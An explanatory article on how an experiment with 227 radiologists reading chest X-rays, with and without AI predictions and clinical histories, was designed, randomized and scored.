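# The design of the Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz experiment on radiologists and AI assistance

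## What the experiment asked, and who and what took part

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images at the request of a treating physician. The experiment, which began in January 2022, had 227 of them read chest X-rays of past patients over a remote interface. They read the X-rays with or without predictions from an AI model, and with or without the patient's clinical history, meaning the treating doctor's notes, the vital signs and the laboratory results available at the time of the X-ray. The experiment was designed by Nikhil Agarwal and Tobias Salz, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); Alex Moehring, now at the Wharton School; and Pranav Rajpurkar, who works on medical AI at Harvard Medical School. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) is the latest account of the experiment, dated 12 August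 2026. Earlier versions go back to July 2023 and differ in places.

### Assist or replace

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Skeptics replied that radiologists would do best with AI as an aid. US regulatory practice fits the skeptics' view, since the AI tools approved for clinical decisions typically support a doctor rather than run on their own. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz treat the disagreement as a question about design: if an AI outperforms most radiologists, should it assist them or replace them?

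The AI in the experiment outperformed 78% of the readers by the main measure, but radiologists often know things about a patient that the X-ray doesn't show. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of an opacity, a pale patch on the image that could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough in the patient's history suggests pneumonia, and so pus. Without a cough, the patch could be blood, which makes cancer more likely. An AI that takes only the image as input cannot use this history. Training an AI on histories is hard because US privacy law requires people to review the text by hand before researchers can use it, while large sets of images are much easier to assemble.

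In principle, a radiologist can use the patient's history to improve on the AI's prediction. A radiologist who weighed both correctly would do at least as well, on average, as either the radiologist or the AI alone, and the only remaining argument for automation would be the cost of the doctor's time. But people often weigh probabilities badly, and those who do may perform worse with a good prediction than without one. Whether AI should assist or replace radiologists therefore depends on how much the history helps and how radiologists actually use the prediction, so the experiment had to measure both.

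### Why past cases and not hospital records

Hospital records are of limited use for finding out, because doctors order confirming tests mainly for patients whom a radiologist already suspected of having a disease. If a radiologist dismisses a shadow that an AI would have flagged, nobody orders a further test, and there is no record of which was right. Economists call this the selective labels problem. Many chest findings also have no definitive test. For example, only imaging, chest surgery or an autopsy can establish that a heart is enlarged. Statistical corrections for selective labels estimate quantities for a whole population but don't provide an answer for an individual case.

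Having radiologists read past cases afresh avoids this problem. The researchers could set a diagnostic standard for every case, suspicious-looking or not, by having five chest radiologists assess them all. They could also decide what information each reader had. Doing that with patients awaiting treatment would raise ethical problems, and Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues (2025) give this as one reason for using retrospective cases in *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*. Reading remotely changes realism little, because many radiologists already work that way. The stakes were lower than in practice, however, because the readers knew that the cases were past ones and that their answers would not affect anyone's treatment.

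### The four information conditions

The radiologists always had the X-ray. The researchers used a two-by-two design, independently varying whether the radiologists also had AI assistance and whether they had the clinical history.

| | Without AI assistance | With AI assistance |
|---|---|---|
| **Without clinical history** | X-ray only | X-ray with AI |
| **With clinical history** | X-ray with clinical history | X-ray with both |

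The X-ray-only condition gives the fairest comparison between the radiologist and the AI, because both use only the X-ray. The condition that adds both the AI's predictions and the patient's clinical history comes closest to what a hospital would get if it bought such a tool and changed nothing else.

The scheme allows three estimates. Write E for the average error in a condition. The effect of AI assistance on a reader without the history is E(X-ray with AI) − E(X-ray only), and the effect of the history on a reader without AI is E(X-ray with clinical history) − E(X-ray only). The remaining estimate is the interaction:

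[E(X-ray with both) − E(X-ray with clinical history)] − [E(X-ray with AI) − E(X-ray only)]

A negative interaction would mean that AI assistance helps radiologists more when they also have the patient's history, for instance because it helps them judge when to overrule the prediction. A value near zero would mean that AI assistance helps about as much with the history as without it.

The researchers told readers in the instructions that the information shown with each case was chosen at random. Otherwise, a reader might have thought that predictions were being withheld on hard cases and treated a missing prediction as a clue. The experiment used three separate designs to assign readers and cases to the four conditions.

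### The readers

Of the 227 readers, 194 came through teleradiology companies, which read images remotely for US healthcare providers and employ radiologists in the United States and abroad. American hospitals routinely use these companies, even when they have their own radiologists on call. The researchers paid the companies between $7.50 and $13 per case. The companies also paid their radiologists by the case, but the range does not show how much the radiologists received. Some of these readers could also earn a bonus for accuracy.

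The other 33 were staff radiologists at VinMec, a healthcare system in Vietnam. One of the designs required the same people to return for four sessions over several months, and the researchers needed a partner who could guarantee that. VinMec was developing its own AI and agreed to help in exchange for recognition in the publication of the dataset. Its radiologists were not paid. Agarwal and colleagues report that these radiologists performed very similarly to the paid readers, which is some evidence that pay did not drive the quality of the readings, although the two groups also differ in many other ways.

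About 14% of the readers were based in the United States and 15% had a degree from a US institution (the 2025 data paper reports slightly different shares, such as 17% and 20%). About 44% were affiliated with a large clinic and 63% with an academic institution. Around 60% had used radiology AI tools before. Agarwal and colleagues state that all participants routinely diagnose US patients. This is plausible for the teleradiologists but less so for the staff of a Vietnamese hospital system.

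The readers' experience is the least certain item in this profile. Moehring and colleagues give an average of 22 years. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analyzed 140 of the same readers and found a median of 6 years among the 136 with survey data. It is difficult to explain so wide a gap by a few very long careers raising the average. Of those 136 readers, 35, or about a quarter, specialized in chest radiology. Most readers were therefore professionals without that specialty, whereas all five doctors who provided the diagnostic standard had it.

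The radiologists in the experiment departed from the diagnostic standard about as often as the Stanford radiologists who first read the X-rays. The researchers used an algorithm to sort the Stanford radiologists' written reports into positive and negative findings, then compared these with the readings participants made with the patient's history and without AI. On the two broad categories in the main analysis (the top-level findings, airspace opacity and cardiomediastinal abnormality), the Stanford radiologists departed from the standard in 19.4% of judgments. The participants' rate was within a tenth of a percentage point of that, with a standard error of 1.6 points. This is good evidence that low stakes or cheap labor did not produce careless readings, though the comparison covers only yes-or-no answers and relies on an algorithm's interpretation of free text.

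### The cases and their histories

The cases came from Stanford University's healthcare system. The researchers began with 500 patients who had possible chest disease and no earlier X-ray on record, then excluded children and images that a radiologist judged to be of poor quality, leaving 324 cases. Because the patients had no earlier X-rays, no reader had to do without an older image that a radiologist would normally want for comparison. However, the experiment provides no evidence about follow-up X-rays, which radiologists often use to check whether something has changed.

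Yu and colleagues note that the data collection did not use enrichment, the practice of adding sick patients to give a study more positive cases. Disease was therefore uncommon in the sample. By the diagnostic standard, the two top-level findings were present in 14.7% of patient-finding pairs, and the share across all findings for which the AI gave predictions was 4.3%. Most of the readers' work was recognizing that a finding was absent, as it is in practice.

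A clinical history consisted of the indication (the treating doctor's reason for ordering the X-ray), vital signs and laboratory results. In the largest of the three designs, the average case had about 34 laboratory values, of which about six were flagged as abnormal. The indications varied widely. One was the single word "trauma", and another gave only an age, a sex and "chest pain". A longer one described a man of 55 with gastroparesis (a disorder in which the stomach empties too slowly) who had come in after a day of vomiting, retching and chest discomfort. His doctor was worried about a collapsed lung, a perforated organ or air in the middle of the chest. In another, the doctor of a woman of 74 who had fallen with nobody present asked the radiologist to rule out a rib fracture, pneumonia or fluid around the lung. One history was largely about how to take the X-ray, because the patient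 had just received a pacemaker and was not to lift his arms above his shoulders.

The researchers checked the histories by hand to remove identifying details but did not rewrite them to a common standard. Any benefit the experiment measured from clinical history is therefore an average over notes as busy doctors write them, some useful and some nearly empty. Complete notes might well help radiologists more.

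### The AI

The AI assistance came from CheXpert, a model that Stanford researchers built for academic purposes. Rajpurkar, one of the four experimenters, helped create it. In *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) assembled 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients. To label the X-rays, they wrote a program that searched the accompanying radiology reports for 14 observations and recorded where a report was uncertain. They used these labels to train neural networks that estimate the probability of each observation from an X-ray.

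The version in the experiment is a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, which detects local patterns in an image and combines them into larger ones. Its layers are grouped into blocks, and each layer receives the output of every earlier layer in its block, whereas in most convolutional networks a layer receives only the output of the one before it. The network takes images of 320 by 320 pixels, a much lower resolution than the radiologists saw on their screens. None of the images in the experiment was in its training data, so it could not have memorized the answers.

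For each case with AI assistance, the reader received probabilities on a scale from 0 to 100 for 15 findings, including airspace opacity, an enlarged heart, fluid around the lung and a collapsed lung. (The model has 14 outputs, but the interface showed its single prediction for fractures twice, under ribs and under shoulder.) The reader saw only these numbers, with no highlighting of the part of the image behind each prediction. Yu and colleagues count this as a limitation because such cues might have helped readers tell good predictions from bad ones. The reader received no predictions for findings outside the list.

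### AUROC

The main measure for comparing the AI with a radiologist is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen case with a finding has a higher reported probability of that finding than a randomly chosen case without it, counting a tie as half. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1.

Suppose two patients have a collapsed lung and three do not. A reader gives the two sick patients probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, and the other three 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a sick patient with a healthy one. The 0.8 is higher than all three healthy patients' probabilities, while the 0.4 is higher than two of them but lower than the 0.5. The reader therefore ranks five of the six pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of about 0.83.

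The AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities. If the reader halved every probability, the AUROC would stay the same, even though the reader would be far too doubtful about the sick patients. It is therefore a fair way to compare people who use a probability scale differently, but a poor check on whether their probabilities are right. It also has an advantage over accuracy, the share of correct answers, when disease is rare. If a finding is present in 4.3% of cases, someone who always answers "absent" is right 95.7% of the time but has an AUROC of only 0.5.

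### What readers learned about the AI beforehand

The radiologists needed some idea of how good the AI's predictions were to combine them sensibly with their own judgment, so the researchers gave them written instructions and a video. The instructions described the tool as the work of a leading team at Stanford, explained that it used only the X-ray, and cited Irvin and colleagues' finding that it performed at or near expert level. A chart showed its accuracy and AUROC, with a definition of AUROC in words.

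The evidence for the expert-level claim was narrower than the wording suggests. Irvin and colleagues had compared their best model with three radiologists on five findings in 500 X-ray studies. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the model beat two of the three radiologists on all five findings and all three radiologists on three of the findings.

The radiologists then saw 50 randomly chosen example X-rays, each with the AI's predictions. As described in the instructions, the examples included no expert answer, so radiologists could check a prediction only against their own reading of the image. Such examples show how the AI behaves, such as how often it gives a middling probability, but are less suited to teaching radiologists when the AI is right and they are wrong.

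Before starting, every reader had to answer eight true-or-false questions correctly. One tested whether readers knew that the AI did not use the clinical history. Another tested whether they knew how to interpret a missing prediction, and specifically whether it meant that the AI had predicted the finding to be absent. A third covered what a predicted probability of 80% means, which is that 80 of 100 such cases have the finding. Others covered the reader's own task, such as how to divide probability between two diagnoses when one is twice as likely as the other. Readers in two of the three designs also worked through practice cases, eight of them in the largest design.

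Few readers seem to have dismissed the tool. In the survey at the end, 16% thought it inaccurate and 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice. Of 104 readers who commented on the tool, two seemed confused by it. However, none of the eight questions addressed the fact that the AI and the reader draw on the same image, which makes their agreement weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent sources.

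### Registration and dates

The researchers registered the experiment in two parts with the American Economic Association's registry of randomized trials. *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal 2022, entry 8799) covers the design with four sessions, in which each radiologist reads the same 60 cases under all four conditions. They registered this part on 13 January 2022, and the trial dates run from that day to 31 May 2022. They planned for 30 to 35 radiologists, and the 33 from VinMec are within that range.

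Entry 9620, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence (Teleradiology Version)* (Agarwal, 2022), is a follow-on registration for the two designs that used teleradiology companies, and it adds the random assignment of accuracy bonuses. It was registered on 20 June 2022, two days before the listed start. The target was 250 radiologists, with 200 reading 60 cases each and 50 making 100 readings each, but recruitment reached only 159 and 35, respectively. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) released results in July 2023 in an earlier version of *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, so much of the reading must have finished well before the listed end date of 31 December 2023.

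Both entries list the same two primary outcomes, the error in the probability assessment and an incorrect recommendation on treatment or follow-up, but they differ in the findings these apply to. Entry 8799 lists all findings pooled and all findings with AI predictions pooled. The top-level findings with AI predictions, which the main analysis uses, appear as a primary group only in entry 9620, which the researchers registered after the listed end of the first trial. That choice came before the data from the teleradiology readers but, according to the registry's summaries, after the data from the VinMec readers.

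## How readers and cases were assigned to the four conditions

Agarwal and colleagues decided against the simplest design, which would have given each radiologist one information condition and compared the four groups, because radiologists are expensive to recruit and differ greatly in skill. Yu and colleagues found that readers' average error without AI, on a scale from 0 to 100, ranged from about 6 points for the best reader to about 14 for the worst. The effect of AI assistance on individual readers was much smaller, ranging from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 1.4. With a few dozen readers in each group, chance differences in skill between the groups could easily hide an effect of that size.

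A little algebra makes the problem clearer. Suppose N readers each read m cases. Let s² be the variance in skill between readers, and e² the variance between one reading and the next by the same reader. If half the readers always have AI and the other half never do, the variance of the estimated AI effect is

(4/N) × (s² + e²/m)

If every reader instead has AI for half of the cases, it is

(4/N) × (e²/m)

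Skill drops out because each reader serves as his or her own comparison. Giving readers more cases shrinks e²/m but leaves s² untouched, so an experiment with separate groups needs more readers, which is the expensive part. (Readers also differ in how they respond to AI, which adds a further term to both formulas.)

The researchers also wanted to know how a radiologist revises a judgment after seeing a prediction. They needed the same reader to assess the same case with and without AI, but a reader who sees a case again may remember it. They ran three designs that deal with memory differently. Design 1 never repeats a case, design 2 puts weeks between repetitions, and design 3 always shows the AI's prediction last. Each reader took part in only one design, but the differences are easiest to see by imagining one radiologist, Dr. Brandt, in each of them.

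### Design 1: new cases in every condition

In Design 1, each of the 159 readers completed eight practice cases and then read 60 cases in four blocks of 15, with a different information condition in each block. Each reader got one of the 24 possible orders of the conditions at random, and the cases were also randomly assigned to blocks. No reader saw the same patient twice. A randomly chosen half of the readers could also earn a bonus for accuracy.

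Dr. Brandt reads each case only once, so she has no earlier reading to remember, but her 15 cases with AI are different patients from her 15 without. Only about two patients in a block of 15 have airspace opacity, so one block can easily be harder than the next, and her results alone would be weak evidence about the effect of AI. Across 159 readers, the differences between blocks largely average out because every case has the same chance of appearing in each condition. But design 1 cannot show how Dr. Brandt would have read one of her AI cases without the AI.

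### Design 2: the same cases in all four conditions

The 33 VinMec radiologists took part in design 2. In this design, Dr. Brandt again has 60 cases, but she reads all of them in each of four sessions, for 240 readings in total. She might read a patient's X-ray with AI in the first session, with both AI and clinical history in the second, with neither in the third, and with only the history in the fourth.

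According to Agarwal's registration, the researchers took a random sample of 60 cases for each reader. They then chose a schedule at random from all those in which each session had 15 cases in each condition and each case went through all four conditions by the end. Moehring and colleagues report that the condition changed after every five cases within a session, so each reader worked through 12 batches per session, in random order.

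This removes differences in difficulty and skill, because the comparison is between one person's readings of the same case. But if Dr. Brandt still remembers the AI's prediction when she reads the case with the X-ray only, her reading is not truly unaided, and the measured effect of AI will tend to be too small. The researchers therefore required a washout, a gap of at least two weeks between sessions.

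Two weeks is a fairly short gap for this kind of study. The three readers in *Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Detecting Chest Pathologies* waited one month between reading X-rays without AI and reading them with it. In *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme*, six radiologists labeled 100 chest X-rays twice, at least three weeks apart. But Dr. Brandt sees predictions for 30 cases in each session, with 15 numbers per case. Few people would remember many of those 450 numbers two weeks later, although they might remember a striking image.

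### Design 3: first without AI, then with it

Design 3, with 35 readers, was a safeguard in case the washout failed. Each reader read 50 cases without AI and then the same 50 with it, and had the clinical history for the same 25 cases both times. The researchers randomized which cases came with the history and whether the reader saw those before or after the others, but they did not randomize the order of the AI conditions.

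With this order, memory of the AI's prediction cannot affect Dr. Brandt's unaided reading, because she has not yet seen the prediction. She may well remember her first answer at the second reading, but that does little harm to a study of how she revises it. At the second reading she has the same information as before, plus the prediction.

The drawback is that every reading with AI is also a second look:

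measured change = effect of AI + effect of a second look

Dr. Brandt might notice a faint shadow on her second reading without the AI's help. She might also be tired by then and read carelessly. Design 3 alone can't separate these effects from the AI's effect, however many readers take part. Design 3 also had no practice cases, so readers were still getting used to the interface during some of their unaided readings.

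Other researchers have varied the order instead. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists read 50 X-rays twice, once with AI and once without, and the AI-assisted reading was equally likely to come first or second. This cancels out the effect of a second look on average, but half of the unaided readings follow an assisted one. The study had no formal washout period, so readers could have remembered the AI's output during those unaided readings.

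Agarwal and colleagues argue that designs 1 and 2 rule out learning effects. This only partly answers the objection about second looks, since design 1 has none and those in design 2 come weeks later. Comparing designs 1 and 3 is more direct. The measured effect of AI on the deviation from the diagnostic standard (the distance between a reader's reported probability and the standard's 0 or 1) was practically the same in both, with a standard error of 0.008 for the difference. If AI affects both groups of teleradiologists alike, a second look changed the average deviation by at most about 0.016 in either direction. The average deviation was 0.22, so a large effect is unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

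### How the readings add up

| | Design 1 | Design 2 | Design 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Readers** | 159 | 33 | 35 |
| **Readings per reader** | 60 | 240 | 100 |
| **Times a reader sees each case** | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| **Assigned at random** | Order of conditions; cases in each condition | Sample of cases; order of conditions within and across sessions | Cases with history; whether they come first |
| **Total readings** | 9,540 | 7,920 | 3,500 |
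| **Observations for two findings** | 19,080 | 15,840 | 7,000 |

The radiologists completed 20,960 readings in total. The main analysis uses two answers from each reading, one per top-level finding, which gives 41,920 observations. The VinMec radiologists are 15% of the readers but supply 38% of the observations, so this one Vietnamese hospital system has more weight in the pooled results than its share of readers.

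The observations are not independent. Each of the 324 cases received about 65 assessments on average, so many readers could misjudge the same difficult case. Agarwal and colleagues calculate standard errors that allow for related errors by the same reader and on the same patient.

The relevant pairs for studying how readers revise their judgments are those in which one reader assessed the same case with and without AI, and the history was available both times or neither time. Design 1 has no such pairs, design 2 has 33 × 60 × 2 = 3,960, and design 3 has 35 × 50 = 1,750, for a total of 5,710.

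### Balance

Agarwal and colleagues checked whether random assignment had produced similar cases in the four conditions by comparing 12 characteristics, including the AI's prediction, the patient's age and the number of laboratory values. In design 1, airspace opacity was present in 16.3% of cases with the X-ray only, 14.9% with the history, 16.6% with AI and 15.9% with both. Differences at least this large would arise by chance about 40% of the time. Pulse rate had the lowest p-value (0.074), but its averages ranged only from 92.3 to 92.9 beats per minute.

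In Design 2, each case appears in every condition, so the conditions are exactly balanced over the four sessions as a whole. The researchers also ran 48 tests of balance within sessions, and the lowest p-value was 0.052. On average, two or three of 48 p-values would fall below 0.05 by chance, so there is no sign of imbalance.

The researchers report no balance test for design 3, explaining that each reader assesses the same patients with and without AI. This reason holds for the AI comparison, but the cases with and without clinical history were different patients, so a balance table for the history would have been useful.

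### Carry-over

Comparing readers with themselves can bias the estimated effect, because what they experience in one condition may carry over to the next. In *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, Liu and Zhang (2026) work out this bias for an experiment with two periods, in which half of the participants have the treatment first and half have it second. In the first period, the difference between the groups estimates the true average effect, τ. In the second, it estimates τ + δ, where δ is the gap between what the two groups carry over from the first period. Averaging the periods gives τ + δ/2, so carry-over causes no bias if it is equal in both groups on average.

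Suppose AI lowers a reader's average error by 0.02, and the reader keeps half of this improvement after the AI is taken away. In the second period, readers with AI are then compared with readers who have just lost it, and the difference is only 0.01. Averaging this with the first period's 0.02 gives 0.015, a quarter less than the true effect. Something similar could happen in design 1 if Dr. Brandt picked up a habit from the AI and kept it in the next block. Randomizing the order spreads the effects of such habits across the conditions but doesn't guarantee that they cancel.

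In design 2, the researchers tested directly for carry-over, meaning whether AI predictions shown in the first session influenced readers' answers in the second. They measured how far second-session answers were from the AI's predictions, and compared cases the reader had seen with AI in the first session to those seen without it. They did this separately for cases shown with and without AI in the second session. Readers moved toward predictions shown in the second session but not toward those shown only in the first.

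The measure is a good choice because AI assistance moves readers' answers about 0.04 closer to the AI's predictions. This effect is much clearer than any effect on accuracy, so lingering memory should be easier to detect. But the test covers only the first two sessions. By the fourth, a reader who assesses a case without AI has already seen the AI's prediction for that case twice. The test also does not show whether readers remembered the clinical history, which could affect a later reading with only the X-ray.

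Liu and Zhang warn against relying on a passed carry-over test. They show that, under mild conditions, the usual test has less power than a test for the treatment effect that uses only the first period. In data from a survey experiment with 453 respondents, they created carry-over by subtracting 0.20 points on a three-point scale from one group's second answers, and the test did not detect it. They recommend giving a substantive reason to expect equal carry-over and calculating how large a difference in carry-over would overturn the result. In design 2, the washout and the large number of predictions give a fairly good reason. In design 1, the blocks follow one another directly, but the cases are new, so only general habits can carry over.

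### Practice

Readers became much faster over the four sessions of design 2. In the first session, they spent 47 seconds more per case than readers in design 1, after adjustment for the case's position in the session. By the fourth, they spent 33 seconds less, a drop of 80 seconds. Over all sessions, they actively worked on each case for an average of 166 seconds. They also made about 13 fewer clicks per case by the end, which suggests that they had learned to use the interface efficiently. Some of the gain could also come from recognizing the cases, since readers in design 2 saw the same cases again as they gained practice.

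This speed-up does not distort the comparison between conditions in design 2, because each session contains all four in equal numbers. The effect of AI on active time also did not differ detectably between sessions and designs (p = 0.73). Agarwal and colleagues leave design 3 out of their analysis of time because all of its readings with AI come last, so the speed-up would make AI appear to save time.

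Their statement that they find no evidence that order affected accuracy seems slightly too strong for design 2. In the first session, its readers' deviation from the diagnostic standard was 0.027 higher than that of readers in design 1, with a standard error of 0.013. By the fourth session the gap was only 0.004. The narrowing may reflect some improvement with practice, although the reported results include no direct test of the change between sessions. The effect of AI on accuracy, which matters more here, did not vary detectably across sessions and designs (p = 0.92).

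Yu and colleagues say they could not study whether readers get better at using AI as they see more cases, because the conditions came in random order. Comparing the sessions gives only a rough answer, based on 33 readers over a few months.

### The first condition alone

Another check avoids carry-over altogether by using only the first condition each reader encountered in designs 1 and 2. It keeps each reader's first 15 cases in design 1 and first five in design 2, which gives 2,550 readings and 5,100 observations. Each reader then contributes to only one condition, as in the simple experiment with separate groups that the researchers had decided against.

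In this comparison, the estimated effect of AI on the deviation from the diagnostic standard is 0.011 (standard error 0.018), compared with 0.003 (standard error 0.004) in the full data. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the estimates are statistically indistinguishable. This is only partly reassuring, because the 95% confidence interval from the first condition runs from about −0.02 to 0.05, which is wide enough that considerable carry-over could go undetected.

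Having readers work in several conditions reduced the standard error, so the experiment could detect smaller effects. An experiment usually has an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times the standard error of its estimate. With data from the first condition alone, AI would have to change the average deviation by about 0.050, or 22%, for the effect to be detected that reliably. With the full data, a change of about 0.011, or 5%, is enough.

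Much of this gain comes from having 8.2 times as many observations in the full data, which would reduce the standard error from 0.018 to about 0.006 if they were all independent. Comparing readers with themselves accounts for roughly the rest of the reduction, to 0.004. But this calculation understates the standard error of an experiment with separate groups, because further readings by the same people would not average out differences in skill. To reach 0.004 with one block per reader, the researchers would have needed about 20 times the 192 readers in this check, or nearly 3,900 radiologists.

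## How beliefs, decisions, accuracy and time were measured

Radiologists normally write their reports in free text, which is hard to score. Agarwal and colleagues therefore worked with radiologists at Stanford and at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York to build an interface that collected numbers and yes-or-no answers.

### One case on the screen

Suppose Dr. Brandt has both AI assistance and the clinical history for the case of the 74-year-old woman who had fallen. Dr. Brandt sees the X-ray in high resolution and can zoom in or adjust the brightness and contrast.

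For each finding, she moves a slider to the probability that it is present. The slider has six ranges, labeled with terms that radiologists commonly use:

| Label | Reported probability |
|---|---|
| **Highly unlikely** | Below 10% |
| **Very unlikely** | 10% to just under 30% |
| **Unlikely** | 30% to just under 50% |
| **Possible** | 50% to just under 70% |
| **Likely** | 70% to just under 90% |
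| **Highly likely** | 90% or more |

The slider's labels may help radiologists who think in words, but they could also mislead. Many people would call a 30% chance of pneumonia "possible", but on this slider "possible" starts at 50%. Agarwal and colleagues replaced each reported probability with the midpoint of its range, and the main patterns stayed the same. Fine distinctions within a range therefore matter little, but this test cannot correct for radiologists who chose the wrong range because of its label.

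The form covers 104 findings, arranged in a hierarchy under eight broad categories. Dr. Brandt first enters a probability for airspace opacity. If it is above 10%, she must also assess more specific findings, such as edema (fluid in the lung tissue) and pneumonia. If it is below 10%, everything under airspace opacity automatically gets a probability of zero. For some findings she also enters the severity, size or position. According to Moehring and colleagues, readers could also use a button to set findings to "highly unlikely" all at once, so they could deal with a normal X-ray quickly. Finally, she judges whether the patient is normal overall.

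These shortcuts keep the work manageable but lose some information. If a radiologist thinks there is an 8% chance of airspace opacity and a 6% chance of pneumonia, the data contain a zero for pneumonia. Automatic zeros for rare findings also make average errors look small. With the X-ray only, the average deviation from the diagnostic standard was 0.032 across all findings but 0.226 for the two top-level findings in the main analysis. The 10% rule never fills in an answer for those two, which is a good reason to focus on them.

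### Why readers gave both a probability and a decision

For each finding that Dr. Brandt gives a probability above 10%, and where follow-up makes clinical sense, Dr. Brandt also answers yes or no to treating or investigating it further. The treating doctor usually makes this decision, as the instructions acknowledged, and readers were asked to do their best in both roles.

The decision depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be as well as on the probability. Let p be the probability that the finding is present, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Following up has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. Following up is therefore better when

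p / (1 − p) > F / M

If a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, F/M is 0.5 and Dr. Brandt should follow up whenever the probability of disease is above one third. The researchers need both her probabilities and her decisions to find her actual threshold. They could not tell from her decisions alone whether she follows up often because she thinks disease is likely or because she is afraid of missing it.

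Agarwal and colleagues estimated F/M with a logistic regression, which models how the chance of a follow-up recommendation rises with the reported probability. They let the threshold vary across readers and findings. For the top-level findings, the median estimate of F/M was 0.49, which corresponds to a threshold of about 33%. The middle half of the estimates ran from 0.27 to 1.26, which corresponds to thresholds from 21% to 56%. Two radiologists who report the same probability for a finding may therefore make different recommendations.

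Readers made no follow-up decision below a 10% chance of disease, so these estimates cannot identify someone who would investigate a 5% chance. The method also assumes that readers entered their real beliefs on the slider. If a reader believes 30% but enters 50% because "possible" sounds right, her estimated threshold will be too high, and she will seem more worried about false alarms than she is.

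### Active time and clicks

The software recorded every click, slider movement, zoom and contrast change, and when it happened. Readers had no time limit, and the researchers did not explicitly tell them about the monitoring, so they had little reason to hurry or look busy.

Readers could pause, so the total time a case was open is a poor measure of work. Moehring and colleagues therefore provide both total time and active time, the seconds a reader spent working on the case. Active time still varied widely, with an average of 167 seconds and a standard deviation of 156. To limit the influence of extreme values, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the lowest and highest 5% with the values at the 5th and 95th percentiles. They also excluded five patients because of problems with the time records.

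Agarwal et al. use the number of clicks, around 40 per case, as a rough measure of effort. But both clicks and active time depend partly on the answers. If an AI prediction leads a radiologist to raise her estimate for airspace opacity from 8% to 12%, she has to fill in several more sliders, which takes longer even if she gives the image no further thought. Active time therefore measures how long it takes to complete this form, and AI may affect that differently from the time needed to write an ordinary report.

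### The diagnostic standard

The diagnostic standard came from five board-certified chest radiologists at Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years of experience. They read the cases in random order on the same interface, with the clinical history but without AI. A finding counts as present if the mean of their five probabilities is above 0.5.

Suppose the five experts put the probability of airspace opacity at 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The mean is 0.52, so the finding counts as present. A majority vote would count it as absent, since three of the five think it is probably absent, but averaging takes into account how sure each expert is. Agarwal and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Thomas Wallsten and Adele Diederich, which implies that such an average is highly informative even if the experts differ in skill and make related errors, as long as each is equally likely to err upward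 and downward.

This standard measures agreement with the experts, who can be wrong. If all five overlook a disease, a reader who correctly suspects it gets a worse score, and so does the AI if it suspects the disease. The standard may also favor readers who have the clinical history, because the experts had it too. A note about a cough could lead both the reader and the experts to see pneumonia, whether or not the patient had it. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the experts' access to the history makes it harder for the AI to do well.

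They reply that neither medical tests nor hospital records offer a better standard for an unselected set of cases. They use "accuracy" to mean agreement with the standard, and argue that patients would probably benefit on average if diagnoses came closer to the consensus of several highly experienced specialists. They add that the US Food and Drug Administration often uses similar standards to evaluate medical AI. This is a good defense of the standard for testing whether AI brings ordinary radiologists closer to specialists, but not for testing whether AI can detect disease that specialists miss.

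The researchers also built several alternatives:

| Alternative standard | How it works | Agreement with the main standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Other readers, with history** | Present if the other participants' mean is above 0.5 | 88.9% |
| **Other readers, X-ray only** | Same, but from readings without the history | 89.2% |
| **Lower threshold** | Present if the experts' mean is above 0.3 | 94.1% |
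| **Clear cases only** | Drops cases where the experts' mean is not statistically distinguishable from 0.5 | 100%, but covers only 72.8% of cases |
| **Continuous** | Uses the experts' mean itself instead of 0 or 1 | Not applicable |

The standards based on other readers leave out the answer of the reader being scored, so that readers aren't partly scored against themselves. The version with the history averages about 16 readings per case, so one person's opinion affects it less than it would affect a panel of five, but most of these readers are not chest specialists.

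Agreement of 88.9% between the two standards is not especially high, because marking both top-level findings absent in every case would already agree with the experts' standard 85.3% of the time. Under the experts' standard, 14.7% of these findings are present, compared with 11.0% under the standard based on other participants who read with the clinical history. If the 88.9% refers to the same findings, only about half of the experts' positives are also positive under the participants' standard. The estimated effect of AI shifts somewhat with the choice of standard.

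### The accuracy bonus

Some teleradiologists could win a $120 gift card for accuracy. The share offered this bonus was one half, according to a figure note about design 1, and Agarwal's registration likewise planned incentives for half of the responses. The 30% mentioned in the manuscript's main text is the share of pilot participants who would have won under the bonus rule.

The bonus used the method in *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013), in which a participant wins a fixed prize if her error is smaller than a randomly drawn number. In this experiment, the error was the squared difference between a reader's probabilities and the diagnostic standard, averaged over patients and findings.

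Take a single finding that Dr. Brandt thinks has a 30% chance of being present, and suppose that the random number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Her chance of winning is then 1 minus her squared error:

| Reported probability | Squared error if present | Squared error if absent | Overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 1.00 | 0.00 | 70% |
| **30%** | 0.49 | 0.09 | 79% |
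| **50%** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 75% |

Honest reporting gives her the best chance, and this holds for any belief. If she believes q and reports r, her expected squared error is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

She can't change q(1 − q) by what she reports, and (r − q)² is smallest when r equals q.

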